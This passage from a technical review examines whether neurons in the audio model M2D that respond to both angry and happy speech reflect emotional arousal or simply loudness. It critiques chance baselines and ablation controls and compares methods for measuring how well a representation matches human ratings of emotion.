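| Surge | Octaves of synthesiser notes | 164.9 | 81.7 | 100% | 100% |
| NSynth | Instrument families or octaves | 98.5 | 49.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GTZAN | Music genres | 70.2 | 48.1 | 100% | 75% |
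| GISE-51 | Sound events | 42.3 | 23.4 | 100% | 80% |
| ESC-50 | Sound events | 37.9 | 24.7 | 98% | 94% |
| VoxCeleb1 | Speakers' gender and nationality | 28.7 | 8.4 | 100% | 49% |
| Average | | 101.7 | 55.2 | 100% | 87% |

They conclude that self-supervised training produces neurons for classes the model was never taught, while training on a fixed set of labels may limit what a network can learn. They measured the gap in coverage on four datasets, which do not include CREMA-D. The supervised network also has separate neurons for every emotion, although it was trained on labels for kinds of sound.

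M2D has more neurons per emotion class than the supervised network mainly because each of its neurons is assigned to more classes. The networks are the same size, and the entropy step keeps the same percentage of neurons from each, so M2D can't have many more selective neurons. On CREMA-D, the supervised network's 369 neurons have 592 assignments, or about 1.6 emotions each. Its neurons might even be more selective than M2D's, but Kawamura and colleagues do not report the entropy scores.

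Niizumi and colleagues also ran their linear test on AST, a supervised network trained with AudioSet's labels. Its accuracy on CREMA-D was 57.9%, about 15 points below M2D's. This is better evidence that M2D holds more information about emotion than a supervised network does, but it compares whole representations rather than neurons.

The number of clips per class varies widely between datasets. For VoxCeleb1, Kawamura and colleagues used 1,500 samples covering 35 countries, or about 43 per country. With so few, a neuron whose true firing rate is 50% could easily appear to fire on 42% or 58% of a country's clips, and some neurons will look selective by chance. CREMA-D has about 1,240 clips per emotion, so the equivalent error is one to two percentage points. But those clips come from only 91 actors, so a few unusual performers could still affect the result.

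### What the neurons share

Kawamura and colleagues use the Jaccard coefficient, which they call the common neuron ratio, to measure how much two lists of neurons overlap. It is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons with 20 in common have a ratio of 20/180, or .11.

In M2D, the neurons that responded to each gender in VoxCeleb1's celebrity recordings overlapped with those that did so in CREMA-D, but the supervised network showed almost no such overlap. In both networks, the neurons that responded to each octave overlapped between the two collections of synthesiser notes, and the overlap was greater for the lowest and highest octaves than for those in between. A neuron whose response rises or falls steadily with pitch would produce that pattern, because it would be most active at one end of the range.

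For everyday sounds, the ratios were generally lower. Kawamura and colleagues matched classes with the same meaning in ESC-50 and GISE-51, such as "Thunder" and "thunderstorm". Toilet flushes and laughter had relatively high ratios, but "Train" shared more neurons with "Wind" than with its matching class, probably because recordings of trains often contain wind noise. "Cough" also shared more neurons with "Dog" than with its match, and some coughs sound like barks.

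In these mismatches, where a class sounded like one class but was closer in meaning to another, M2D tended to share neurons between the classes that sounded alike. This is a precedent, in the same model, for the hypothesis that angry and happy speech share neurons because they sound alike. The hypothesis that they share neurons because the emotions themselves are similar would need additional evidence.

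Kawamura and colleagues also compared classes within a single dataset. In both networks, classical music and jazz shared more neurons than other pairs of genres. The researchers suggest that this reflects acoustic differences from genres such as pop, where singing is central. In M2D, German and English shared relatively many neurons with each other, as did Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Kawamura and colleagues link this to language families, since Germanic languages weaken unstressed vowels more than Romance languages do. But Russian is Slavic, so language family doesn't explain why it belongs to the second group. The reason might be some other property of the speech, or how volunteers recorded it.

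### Does the emotion result follow arousal?

In CREMA-D, anger and happiness shared more neurons with each other than with the other emotions. Disgust, fear, neutral and sadness also had relatively high ratios of shared neurons among themselves. Kawamura and colleagues call this pattern "partially aligned with an arousal-based organization of emotions". They cite a 1989 cross-cultural study by Russell and two colleagues for the positions of anger, happiness and sadness on the circumplex, but they do not discuss fear.

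Fear is the main difficulty for their arousal-based reading. In Russell's 1980 sorting data, a word's height on the circle can serve as its arousal, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged the same way as the angles earlier, the heights are .78 for "afraid", .74 for "angry", .11 for "happy" and below zero for "sad". Grouping these four words by arousal would put anger with fear and leave happiness nearer the middle, but M2D's neurons group anger with happiness and fear with sadness.

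If the actors played happiness as excitement, its position beside anger would make sense. That would not explain fear's position, which is near the top in all of Russell's maps. Perhaps CREMA-D's actors expressed fear as quiet dread instead of panic. If so, the neurons could be tracking arousal correctly in these performances, and the mistake would be using the word "fear" to predict arousal. Ratings of how aroused each clip sounds could be used to test these explanations, but Kawamura and colleagues used only the category labels.

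Disgust and neutral add little to the match because neither has an angle in Russell's data. The match is secure only in that anger and sadness are on opposite sides. Any acoustic cue that separates forceful speech from subdued speech, most obviously loudness, would also separate those two.

Valence, the circumplex's other dimension, can hardly be tested with these data, because CREMA-D has no second pleasant emotion with which happiness could share neurons. If valence were the main influence on sharing, anger should overlap with disgust, fear and sadness, and happiness should stand apart. The observed pattern counts against this, but valence could still have a weaker influence, which might become visible if the dataset included emotions such as contentment and pride. CREMA-D also has no calm and pleasant emotion, which leaves a quarter of Russell's circle empty. The two groups of emotions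 are split along only one dimension, which isn't enough to support a two-dimensional model like the circumplex.

### How much sharing to expect by chance

A common neuron ratio means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a lot here. If two emotions had 172 neurons each, drawn at random from all 36,864, they would share 172 × 172 / 36,864, or 0.8 neurons, on average. The ratio would be about .002, so almost any observed overlap would look large against this baseline.

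But the lists come from the pool of about 369 neurons that passed the entropy step, not from the whole network. Two random lists of 172 from that pool would have about 80 neurons in common (172 × 172 / 369), a ratio of .30. A measured ratio of .25 would be a hundred times the whole-network baseline but slightly below the baseline for this pool.

Substantial sharing is unavoidable. The overlap is smallest when the 1,032 assignments are spread as evenly as possible, with 294 neurons assigned to three emotions and 75 to two. Each neuron with three emotions is shared by three pairs of emotions, and each neuron with two is shared by one pair. Summed over the 15 pairs, the overlap is 957, an average of about 64 shared neurons per pair.

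This makes the reported number for anger and happiness puzzling. Kawamura and colleagues describe the sharing between the two emotions as elevated, yet they count 22 shared neurons, about a third of the lowest possible average. There are at least two possible explanations. The 22 may be only the neurons shared by anger and happiness but no other emotion. Or the lists for anger and happiness may be much shorter than average, in which case 22 could be a large part of them.

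The second possibility shows how much the interpretation of these ratios depends on the length of the lists. If anger and happiness had 60 neurons each, chance would give them about 10 in common and a ratio of .09. The actual 22 would give .22, well above chance. The other four emotions would then need an average of 228 neurons each, and two random lists of that length would have a ratio of .45. List length alone would therefore explain the high sharing among disgust, fear, neutral and sadness, without a psychological explanation. If anger and happiness instead had the average 172 neurons each, their 22 shared neurons would give a ratio of .07, far below the .30 expected by chance.

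Kawamura and colleagues do not report the number of neurons for each emotion, the number of distinct neurons across all six, or any chance level. Without these figures, the overlap between anger and happiness could be clearly different from chance or consistent with it. A suitable baseline would come from shuffling the assignments many times, with the number of neurons per emotion and emotions per neuron held fixed, and recording how often each pair of emotions overlaps at least as much as in the real data. Even a pair that passed this test would be one of only a few groupings possible with six labels.

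The results for gender and pitch are better supported because they compare lists from different datasets, each with its own pool of low-entropy neurons. The procedure doesn't force a neuron that is selective for female voices in celebrity interviews to be selective for them in CREMA-D. Chance overlap between datasets may exceed .002, because some neurons could be prone to low scores whatever the labels are, but that wouldn't explain why female lists overlap with female lists and male lists with male lists. An equivalent test for emotion would compare anger neurons from CREMA-D with anger neurons from another corpus.

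### Deactivating the shared neurons

To test whether the shared neurons contribute to recognition, Kawamura and colleagues used a linear classifier that predicts emotion from M2D's representation. They set the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness to zero while M2D processed the clips, then did the same with 22 randomly chosen neurons.

Deactivating the 22 neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness, even though they make up only 0.06% of the network. Accuracy for the other emotions changed only slightly. Deactivating random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. This suggests that the information the classifier uses for anger and happiness passes partly through the 22 neurons.

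The same experiment on music gave a less clear result. Classical music and jazz shared 26 neurons, and the classifier recognised both genres perfectly before these were deactivated. Deactivating them improved the recognition of country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons, causing it to misclassify some clips. That may be right, but if the neurons were specific to classical and jazz, one would expect deactivating them to reduce accuracy on those two genres instead. The test set is also small. In the evaluation by Niizumi and colleagues, whose procedure the study follows, GTZAN has 290 test clips, or about 29 per genre, so one clip changes a genre's accuracy by more than three points. The CREMA-D result is more reliable because it is based on 1,551 test clips, about 260 per emotion.

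The random control is weaker than it appears. The selection rule picks neurons that fire unusually often for anger and happiness. Setting a neuron to zero has little effect on clips where it was hardly active, so any loss of accuracy from deactivating these 22 will tend to be on angry and happy clips. Random neurons are not selected for these emotions, and many of them may rarely fire. The control shows that the chosen neurons matter more than arbitrary ones, but not that selecting by entropy score identifies the ones that matter most for these emotions. Kawamura and colleagues also do not report repeating the random draw, which would show how much its effect varies.

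In the original work on text, Tang and colleagues used a more demanding comparison. They deactivated the neurons for each language in turn and measured the effect on all the other languages. In their largest model, deactivating the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, while deactivating a random set lowered it only to 4.18. Deactivating the French neurons lowered the Chinese rating to 3.69, so part of the damage was not specific to the language. In MelHuBERT, erasing the male and female neurons applied the same comparison to two groups.

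The equivalent test for emotion in M2D would be to deactivate 22 neurons shared by fear and sadness, matched to the original 22 by firing frequency and layer. If this impaired recognition of fear and sadness but not of anger and happiness, the case for separate groups of neurons would be much stronger. That outcome is uncertain, because the entropy score was less effective at identifying useful neurons when Zhao and colleagues applied it to audio-language models.

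## Whether a shared response tracks arousal or the sound of the voice

Vocal effort is how forcefully a speaker seems to produce their voice, which listeners hear in its pitch and timbre as well as its loudness. It is a property of the voice, whereas arousal is a property of the speaker's state. Both differ from the level of the recording, since a shout played softly is still recognisably a shout. A neuron that fires for both angry and happy clips could be tracking the speaker's arousal, their vocal effort or the level of the recording.

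### Why angry and happy voices sound alike

The usual explanation is physiological. Herbert Spencer gave an early version in 1857, arguing that strong feeling sets the muscles to work. A worked-up speaker pushes air through the vocal folds at higher pressure, which makes the voice louder and tends to raise its pitch. The folds also cut off the airflow more abruptly, which adds energy at high frequencies and makes the voice sound sharper. Anger has these effects, and so does happiness if the speaker is excited rather than content.

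Juslin and Laukka (2003), in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, reviewed 104 studies of the voice. Speakers typically talked faster, louder and with more high-frequency energy when they expressed anger or happiness, and did the reverse for sadness. Because the studies measured emotions against different baselines, the review sorts their results into broad levels such as high, medium and low, which show the direction of each effect but not its size.

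Measurements from some newer recordings show how large the acoustic differences between emotions are. For *AlbEmo*, Albanian speakers performed the same sentences in seven emotional styles. Their angry and happy clips were the loudest, and their sad clips were the softest and the lowest in pitch. Sad clips were also the longest, averaging 3.7 seconds, and fearful clips were the shortest, averaging 2.8 seconds. One speaker took 4.8 seconds to say a sentence in a neutral voice and 2.5 seconds to say it in an angry one.

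The resemblance between anger and happiness has limits. In *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking*, the average height of the sound envelope, which traces a recording's amplitude over time, was nearly three times as great for angry speech as for happy speech. *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification* reports pitch in standard deviations above each speaker's own neutral sentences. Happiness averaged 7.18, fear 5.81, anger 5.00 and sadness 3.99, so even sad speech was higher than neutral speech in these recordings. Speakers also differed considerably. *Good vibrations*, a review of research on positive emotions, lists many studies in which happy speech was higher and louder than neutral speech, but the studies disagree about whether it was faster or slower, so "high" and "loud" are fairly safe descriptions of a happy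 voice but "fast" is not.

Acoustic cues can also correlate for reasons that have little to do with emotion. Cai and Xu analysed the Berlin database of emotional speech and found a high correlation between pitch and loudness, which they attribute to how its makers collected the recordings. Pitch also correlated with the balance between low and high frequencies. They link this to the Lombard effect, the way people's voices change when they speak up over noise. In such a dataset, a neuron that responds to any one of these cues will appear to respond to the others.

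Still, the voice conveys more than arousal. In *Acoustic profiles in vocal emotion expression*, Banse and Scherer (1996) found that acoustic measurements reflected the typical intensity of an emotion and also helped distinguish its valence or quality. When they classified emotions from the measurements alone, the errors closely resembled those of human judges. Angry and happy voices therefore differ in ways that a network could learn, and neurons that respond to both must be insensitive to some of those differences.

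### The argument from sound

Applied to M2D, the case against reading the shared neurons as arousal neurons has three premises:

1. The 22 shared neurons fire often for angry and happy clips, and deactivating them impairs the recognition of both.
2. Angry and happy speech tends to be louder and higher than other speech.
3. M2D receives nothing but sound, and its input scaling preserves differences in loudness.

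The neurons may therefore respond to loud or forceful voices and have no further connection with emotion. The third premise is certain and the second has good general support, but Kawamura and colleagues did not measure the loudness or pitch of the CREMA-D clips. This explanation of the overlap is simpler than the other one but does not rule it out.

There is some precedent for networks that rely on simple acoustic features. *AND* removed neurons from a network that classifies everyday sounds, based on the adjectives in each neuron's written description. Removing neurons with basic adjectives, such as "loud" and "high-pitched", lowered accuracy more than removing neurons with abstract ones, such as "dramatic". The difference exceeded 10% when a tenth of the neurons were removed. But removing the "basic" neurons lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing neurons at random, and the network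 had no emotional speech to classify, so this is weak support for the claim about anger and happiness.

Fear helps separate the three possible explanations because each groups it differently. If the neurons tracked arousal as Russell's circle describes it, fear should share neurons with anger. If they tracked pitch, the Albanian recordings suggest that fear should share neurons with happiness. If they tracked loudness, anger and happiness should share neurons, and fear could be separate. M2D's neurons show this last pattern, so loudness fits best, provided that CREMA-D's actors used their voices much as the Albanian speakers did.

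That proviso matters because fearful voices vary in loudness. In the studies Juslin and Laukka reviewed, their loudness clustered at two levels, one high and one low. They suggest that panic is loud and mild fear is soft. If most of CREMA-D's actors performed mild fear, their clips would be low in both loudness and arousal, and M2D's pattern would fit either explanation.

### The reply that arousal is audible

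The points above about loudness and pitch are compatible with the arousal reading. Human listeners have no direct access to a speaker's state either, and they judge arousal from these same cues. Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026), in *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, tried to predict listeners' ratings from 88 standard acoustic measurements. For arousal, the predictions reached an agreement of .536 with the ratings (1 would be perfect). Much of what listeners call arousal is evidently present in fairly simple properties of the sound.

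On this view, a neuron could track arousal by way of loudness, just as a thermometer tracks temperature by way of a liquid's expansion, so the two explanations don't exclude each other.

A thermometer works because hardly anything except temperature changes the volume of the liquid inside it. But many things besides arousal change the loudness of a voice, including the distance to the microphone, background noise and whether the listener is hard of hearing. Both sides agree that sound makes the neuron fire, so the defender has to show that its firing would still follow arousal if loudness changed independently of arousal.

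In ordinary acted recordings, arousal and the sound of the voice seldom vary separately, so the two explanations mostly predict the same results. The table gives some clips for which the predictions differ, and shows whether a neuron tracking arousal or one tracking the sound of the voice should fire on each.

| Clip | Level | Vocal effort | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A furious reply in a hushed voice | No | No | Yes |
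| A calm steward calling out a platform number over station noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| An angry shout, turned down | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calm speech, turned up | Yes | No | No |
| A vacuum cleaner as loud as a shout | Yes | No | No |

Only the hushed reply and the steward separate arousal from effort, and both need careful handling. If the hushed voice carries no sign of anger, no listener could detect it, and a network shouldn't be expected to either. The test therefore needs quiet clips that listeners still rate as highly aroused. Such clips should exist, because when Whiting and colleagues equalised the energy of emotional cries, listeners still gave higher arousal ratings to the more emotional ones.

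The steward poses the opposite problem, because some listeners may hear the raised voice as agitation. A neuron that fires for that voice would then match perceived arousal but not the steward's actual state. Before the test, a researcher has to decide which of the two the neuron is supposed to represent.

The easiest test is whether the 22 neurons fire for loud sounds that aren't speech, such as a vacuum cleaner. Kawamura and colleagues have already run M2D on the everyday noises in ESC-50, so this would take little extra work. If the neurons fire for the loud noises, it will be hard to argue that they represent anything about a speaker. If they stay inactive, sound level alone can't explain the shared response, but vocal effort still could.

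### Valence and the speaker's words

Valence is difficult for a different reason: speech models often predict it from what people say instead of how they say it. In 2022, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on neutral synthetic speech, and it still predicted valence about as well as an earlier leading system had on the original recordings.

A year later, de Oliveira, Raj Prabhu and Gerkmann (2023), in *Leveraging Semantic Information for Efficient Self-Supervised Emotion Recognition with Audio-Textual Distilled Models*, examined which layers of HuBERT are most useful for predicting arousal and valence. They froze its 12 layers and trained a small predictor on a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, learning the weights along with the predictor. For arousal, the layers up to the fourth received the largest weights. For valence, deeper layers did, with a peak at the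 ninth and tenth. Earlier work on wav2vec 2.0 had found that its representations become less acoustic and more linguistic with depth, which suggests that the predictor used words for valence. The weights alone can't prove this, because deep layers also contain information about the voice.

Stronger evidence came from DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT with only two layers. It predicted arousal slightly better than the full model but was much worse at valence (.328 against .440). Adding a transcript raised its valence score to .519 and left arousal almost unchanged.

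Lahtinen and colleagues separated sound and words more systematically. They used recordings of spontaneous Finnish speech, and five listeners rated each of the 2,000 clips in the test set. They trained models on all 127 possible combinations of seven feature sets. Four sets came from the transcript, such as the output of a language model and scores from lists of emotional words. Two came from the sound: the 88 measurements and the representation of ExHuBERT, a version of HuBERT trained on emotion datasets that did not include Finnish. The seventh was the listeners' rating on the other dimension, so a model predicting valence could use the arousal rating.

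The table lists the scores from these experiments. All use the same agreement scale, but the datasets differ, so the useful comparisons are within each study.

| Study | Input | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues | Original podcast speech | .745 | .634 |
| | Transcripts read in a neutral synthetic voice | .041 | .386 |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | Sound only, two-layer model | .622 | .328 |
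| | Sound and transcript | .614 | .519 |
| Lahtinen and colleagues | Both sets of sound features | .686 | .213 |
| | All four sets of text features | .196 | .266 |

In Finnish, sound predicts arousal far better than text does, but the two predict valence about equally poorly. The best combination for valence scored .428, well above either alone. This score slightly overstates the benefit of combining text and sound, because the model also received the listeners' arousal ratings. Those ratings alone predicted valence with a score of .239, and adding them to other inputs improved valence predictions by about .03 on average.

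ExHuBERT's score of .213 for sound probably owed little to the meaning of the words, since the model had no emotion training in Finnish. The voice itself therefore seems to carry some valence. Regularity may be one of the cues. Juslin and Laukka observe that pitch, loudness and timing tend to be more regular for positive emotions than for negative ones, though they present this as a hypothesis that needs more study.

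CREMA-D's actors perform the same 12 sentences in different emotions, so M2D could not have separated the emotions by their wording. Any information about valence in its neurons would have to come from the voice, where the cues to valence are weaker, which may be one reason the shared neurons show no sign of it. In IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, the words vary with the emotion, so a neuron that appears selective for sadness may instead respond to talk of sad things.

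### How far audio-language models rely on words

The risk is greatest in large audio-language models, whose text-trained part already relates words to emotions. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with a benchmark called LISTEN and concluded that six models relied mainly on words. The benchmark has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions: neutral words spoken with emotion, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

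To allow for a model that simply prefers certain answers, Chen and colleagues calculated how often it would be right if it gave the same mix of answers at random:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often the model gives answer i, and qᵢ is how often that answer is correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the neutral sentences as text, it was right 96.6% of the time, but this was no better than its baseline, which was also 96.6% because the correct answer was always "neutral".

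The recordings of the same sentences, which come from five acted corpora including CREMA-D and TESS, are more informative. Five of the six models accept audio, and from the sound alone they were right 16.5% to 34.9% of the time, against baselines of 11% to 13%. Most of them were therefore picking up something from the voice. The best score is fairly close to the 40.9% that human raters achieved on CREMA-D's audio, although the raters had fewer options and heard only one of the five corpora.

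Adding the transcript gives the clearest evidence that words can override the voice. The words were neutral and already in the recording, so the transcript contained nothing new. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, removing about two-thirds of its advantage over the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so the transcript does not lower accuracy in every model.

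Chen and colleagues used sarcastic lines from television to test cases where words and voice conflict. Given only the audio, no model beat 39.0%, the score for always choosing the most common emotion. The models often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests that they detected the sarcasm but could not identify the emotion behind it. They did worst on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, where the top score was 22.7% and always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%. Reliance on words alone is a hard way to explain that result, since these sounds contain no words. The result points to a weakness in recognizing emotion from sound as well as a preference for text.

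The models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. The scores are still relevant to the neurons that Zhao and colleagues found, because Qwen2.5-Omni was one of the models they searched. Testing those neurons on neutral sentences spoken with emotion would show which ones respond to the voice.

### Controls that could separate the readings

The published evidence on the 22 neurons in M2D is the effect of deactivating them and their overlap between emotions. Neither can show whether the neurons respond to arousal or to loudness, but several controls could.

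Level normalisation means scaling every clip to the same average level. If the neurons then lost their preference for anger and happiness, they must have been responding to level. If they kept it, effort and arousal would both remain possible explanations. Scaling also amplifies the background hiss in quiet clips, which gives the network a new clue to how soft the voice originally was. Whiting and colleagues used this kind of control with human listeners. The wav2vec 2.0 models of Baevski and colleagues normalise level as part of their input processing, so loudness would be a less likely explanation for an "anger neuron" there than for one in M2D.

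Resynthesis is more precise. Software can raise the pitch of a sad clip to the level of the same speaker's happy clips without changing the words, timing or loudness. A second version can change only the energy. If a neuron responds to only one version, the difference shows which cue drives it. The comparison should also include a copy processed with no change to pitch or energy, because the processing itself can leave audible traces.

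Psychologists have long run such experiments on people. Juslin and Laukka include one from 1977, in which Scherer and Oshinsky had 48 listeners judge synthetic sequences of tones that differed in features such as pitch, loudness and tempo. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead used synthetic speech that replaced every feature of the speaker's delivery at once. Their results show that their model's arousal predictions depended on delivery, but not whether they depended on pitch, loudness or something else.

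Matched sentences, in which speakers repeat the same words in different emotions, remove the influence of wording. Kawamura and colleagues had this control because they used CREMA-D, and Chen and colleagues built it into LISTEN. Matched sentences do not separate arousal from loudness.

A statistical alternative needs no new recordings. The researcher predicts a neuron's activation from acoustic measurements such as loudness and pitch, subtracts the prediction, and checks whether what remains still varies with arousal. With a single acoustic measurement, this amounts to a partial correlation:

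r(A, S | L) = (r_AS − r_AL · r_SL) / √((1 − r_AL²)(1 − r_SL²))

Suppose a neuron's activation correlates at .50 with the rated arousal of the speaker's state and at .60 with loudness, and that arousal and loudness correlate at .80. The partial correlation between activation and arousal, controlling for loudness, is (.50 − .48) / .48, or about .04. Activation's partial correlation with loudness is about .38 when arousal is controlled for instead. The neuron's apparent link with arousal would then be almost entirely due to loudness.

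Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied whole layers, training small networks to predict mean pitch and other acoustic features from each layer's output. They found that fine-tuning on emotion left most of the predictions about as accurate as before. This method shows which acoustic information a layer contains, but not whether that information alone accounts for the layer's response to emotion.

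Regression can understate a neuron's link with arousal or overstate it. Instruments measure loudness almost exactly, while arousal ratings are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. A neuron that really follows arousal can therefore correlate more strongly with loudness. A link with arousal that remains after the regression may come from a cue that the researcher did not measure, such as a tremor in the voice. If listeners hear arousal mainly through loudness and pitch, subtracting these removes most of the arousal too, so a result near zero would not rule out that the neuron tracks arousal through them. Only clips that are loud but rated low in arousal, or quiet but rated high, can settle that question.

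## Measures of fit between a representation and human dimensions

The controls described so far apply to one neuron at a time. Testing whether a model arranges emotions as people do requires comparing two sets of positions or distances, one from the model and one from human ratings. The methods differ mainly in how much they let a researcher reshape the model's representation to improve the match. The more reshaping a method allows, the less a researcher can infer from a good match about the original arrangement.

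### Linear probes

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a human rating, such as valence, from a model's representation. For a clip with representation x, the prediction is

ŷ = w · x + b

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise this sum over a set of training clips:

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the human rating, and the second term discourages large weights. The researcher then scores the predictions on clips by other actors. Speech researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient:

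CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

In this formula r is the ordinary correlation between ratings and predictions, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. A probe that ranks the clips correctly but overestimates every rating therefore gets a lower score.

A regression probe fits the direction that best predicts whichever labels the researcher supplies, such as valence ratings or speakers' ages. If it predicts valence well, the representation contains information about valence that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that valence is a prominent dimension of the representation, or that the representation has only two dimensions.

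M2D's representation has 3,840 coordinates and CREMA-D gives only six centroids, so a regression probe without the penalty can fit any six numbers exactly, even the number of letters in each emotion's name.

Using thousands of clips removes this problem, but a probe could still predict valence by recognising the emotion class and returning that class's average rating. A linear classifier can already identify most of CREMA-D's emotions from M2D's representation, and this method would work even if the six classes were all equally far apart. To rule it out, the researcher can check whether the probe predicts differences in valence between clips of the same class, or train it on five emotions and test it on the sixth.

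### Tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, has no weights to fit. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of emotions in the model, does the same in the human data, and correlates the two tables:

RSA = corr(D_model(i, j), D_human(i, j)), over all pairs i < j

Six emotions form 15 pairs (6 × 5 / 2). An invented model that represents only loudness places anger at 10, happiness at 8, fear at 5, disgust at 3, neutral at 2 and sadness at 1. The table below shows the distances between them.

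| | Happiness | Fear | Disgust | Neutral | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Happiness | | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fear | | | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Disgust | | | | 1 | 2 |
| Neutral | | | | | 1 |

Similarity analysis compares pairwise distances between emotions, so a dimension affects the result only to the extent that it spreads the emotions apart. The analysis can therefore miss an axis that a probe recovers. Take four emotions that combine high or low arousal with pleasant or unpleasant valence, and suppose that a model places high and low arousal 20 units apart but pleasant and unpleasant valence only 2 units apart. A probe can rescale the valence coordinate and predict valence perfectly. But the distance is 2 for emotions that differ only in valence, 20 for those that differ only in arousal, and 20.1 for those that differ in both. The rank correlation between these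 distances and the differences in valence is exactly 0, compared with .87 for arousal.

Both results are correct because valence is present in this model but has almost no influence on which emotions are close together. A low similarity score can't rule out that a network uses valence, because a later layer could amplify the small valence coordinate, as the probe does.

Regression and similarity analysis also diverge, though less sharply, in brain research. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' representations of image captions with eight people's brain responses to the 906 images. Regression gave significant predictions for at least 90% of the measured locations in every case. Similarity analysis of the same data gave significant correlations throughout the areas that respond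 to faces and bodies, but did so less consistently in the areas that respond to places.

The choice of correlation also matters because the usual rank correlation can favour a theory that only sorts emotions into groups over a correct, more detailed one. Sorting into groups predicts many tied distances, and *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* recommends Kendall's τ_A for such predictions because it gives no credit for ties. For example, dividing six emotions into groups of two and four predicts seven short distances and eight long ones. These 15 distances form 105 pairs, and the grouping predicts an order for only 56 of them, so τ_A can't exceed .53, whereas the usual rank correlation can reach .87.

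### Principal components of the centroids

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The researcher puts the centroids in a matrix C with one row per emotion, subtracts the average row from each row, and calculates the eigenvectors of CᵀC. Each eigenvalue λ measures the variation along its eigenvector, so the first two components account for (λ₁ + λ₂) / Σλ of the total variation.

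Principal component analysis of the emotion centroids doesn't use the human ratings, so a first component that matches arousal is better evidence of fit than a successful arousal probe. This advantage shrinks if the researcher searches the components for a match. Six centroids have at most five components, and the squared correlations of any set of ratings with those five add up to 1, so at least one component will correlate with valence at about .45 or more in absolute value, whatever the model has learned.

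The share of variance also needs a baseline. Six unrelated points in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so each of their five principal components accounts for about a fifth of the variance, and any two account for about 40%.

Even a very high share of explained variance doesn't establish the shape of the data. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) reanalysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. Two components account for about 94% of the variance, and a plot of them suggests a cluster. A mapping method that keeps neighbouring data points together produced a ring instead, and Marchetti concludes that the component plot is misleading.

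That conclusion is doubtful because the ring appeared with cosine distance but not with ordinary distance. Cosine distance compares the directions of two points from the average and ignores how far they are from it. If the data lie near a plane and surround their average, cosine distance makes even a solid disc look like a ring. The same would happen to emotion centroids, so if a researcher subtracts their average and then uses cosine distance, the method partly produces the circle.

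Other sources of variation can also hide a real circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) examined a language model doing arithmetic with days of the week. Principal components alone showed no clear circle for the answers, but one appeared after a regression removed the effects of the two quantities in the question. The equivalent for CREMA-D would be to subtract the averages for each actor and sentence before looking for a circle. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that methods like principal component analysis optimise particular statistical properties, which need not correspond to the most intuitive explanation.

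### Procrustes alignment and kernel alignment

Procrustes alignment compares two maps directly. Let X hold the emotions' positions in a two-dimensional map of the model, and Y their human ratings for valence and arousal, both centred on zero. The researcher finds the rotation Q and the scale s that bring the maps closest together, and measures the fit:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − sXQ‖² / ‖Y‖²

Unlike a probe, this procedure can't stretch valence relative to arousal. But it uses only the two-dimensional map, so a good fit doesn't rule out a lot of other structure in the model.

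Two unrelated maps also match to some extent. If the points in both are random and normally distributed, R² is 1 / (n − 1) on average for n emotions, even when mirror images aren't allowed. With six emotions the average is .20, and one random map in 20 scores above .53. With 17 emotions, these figures fall to .06 and .18. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) studied text models and had human ratings for 17 emotions. They tested significance by shuffling the labels 2,000 times and realigning the maps each time.

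Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares complete representations without reducing them to a map. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where each column of X and Y has an average of zero and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA equals 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other. The two can have different numbers of coordinates, so a researcher can compare M2D with another network or with a table of ratings. The dimensions with the most variance dominate the result, so CKA can miss a small valence axis much as similarity analysis does.

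### How one gradient becomes an arch

Multidimensional scaling draws a map from a table of distances. The classical version calculates

B = −½ J D² J

where D² contains the squared distances and J subtracts the row and column averages. The eigenvectors of B, multiplied by the square roots of their eigenvalues, give the coordinates. If emotions differ along only one gradient, such as loudness, the map ought to be a straight line, yet it often comes out as an arch.

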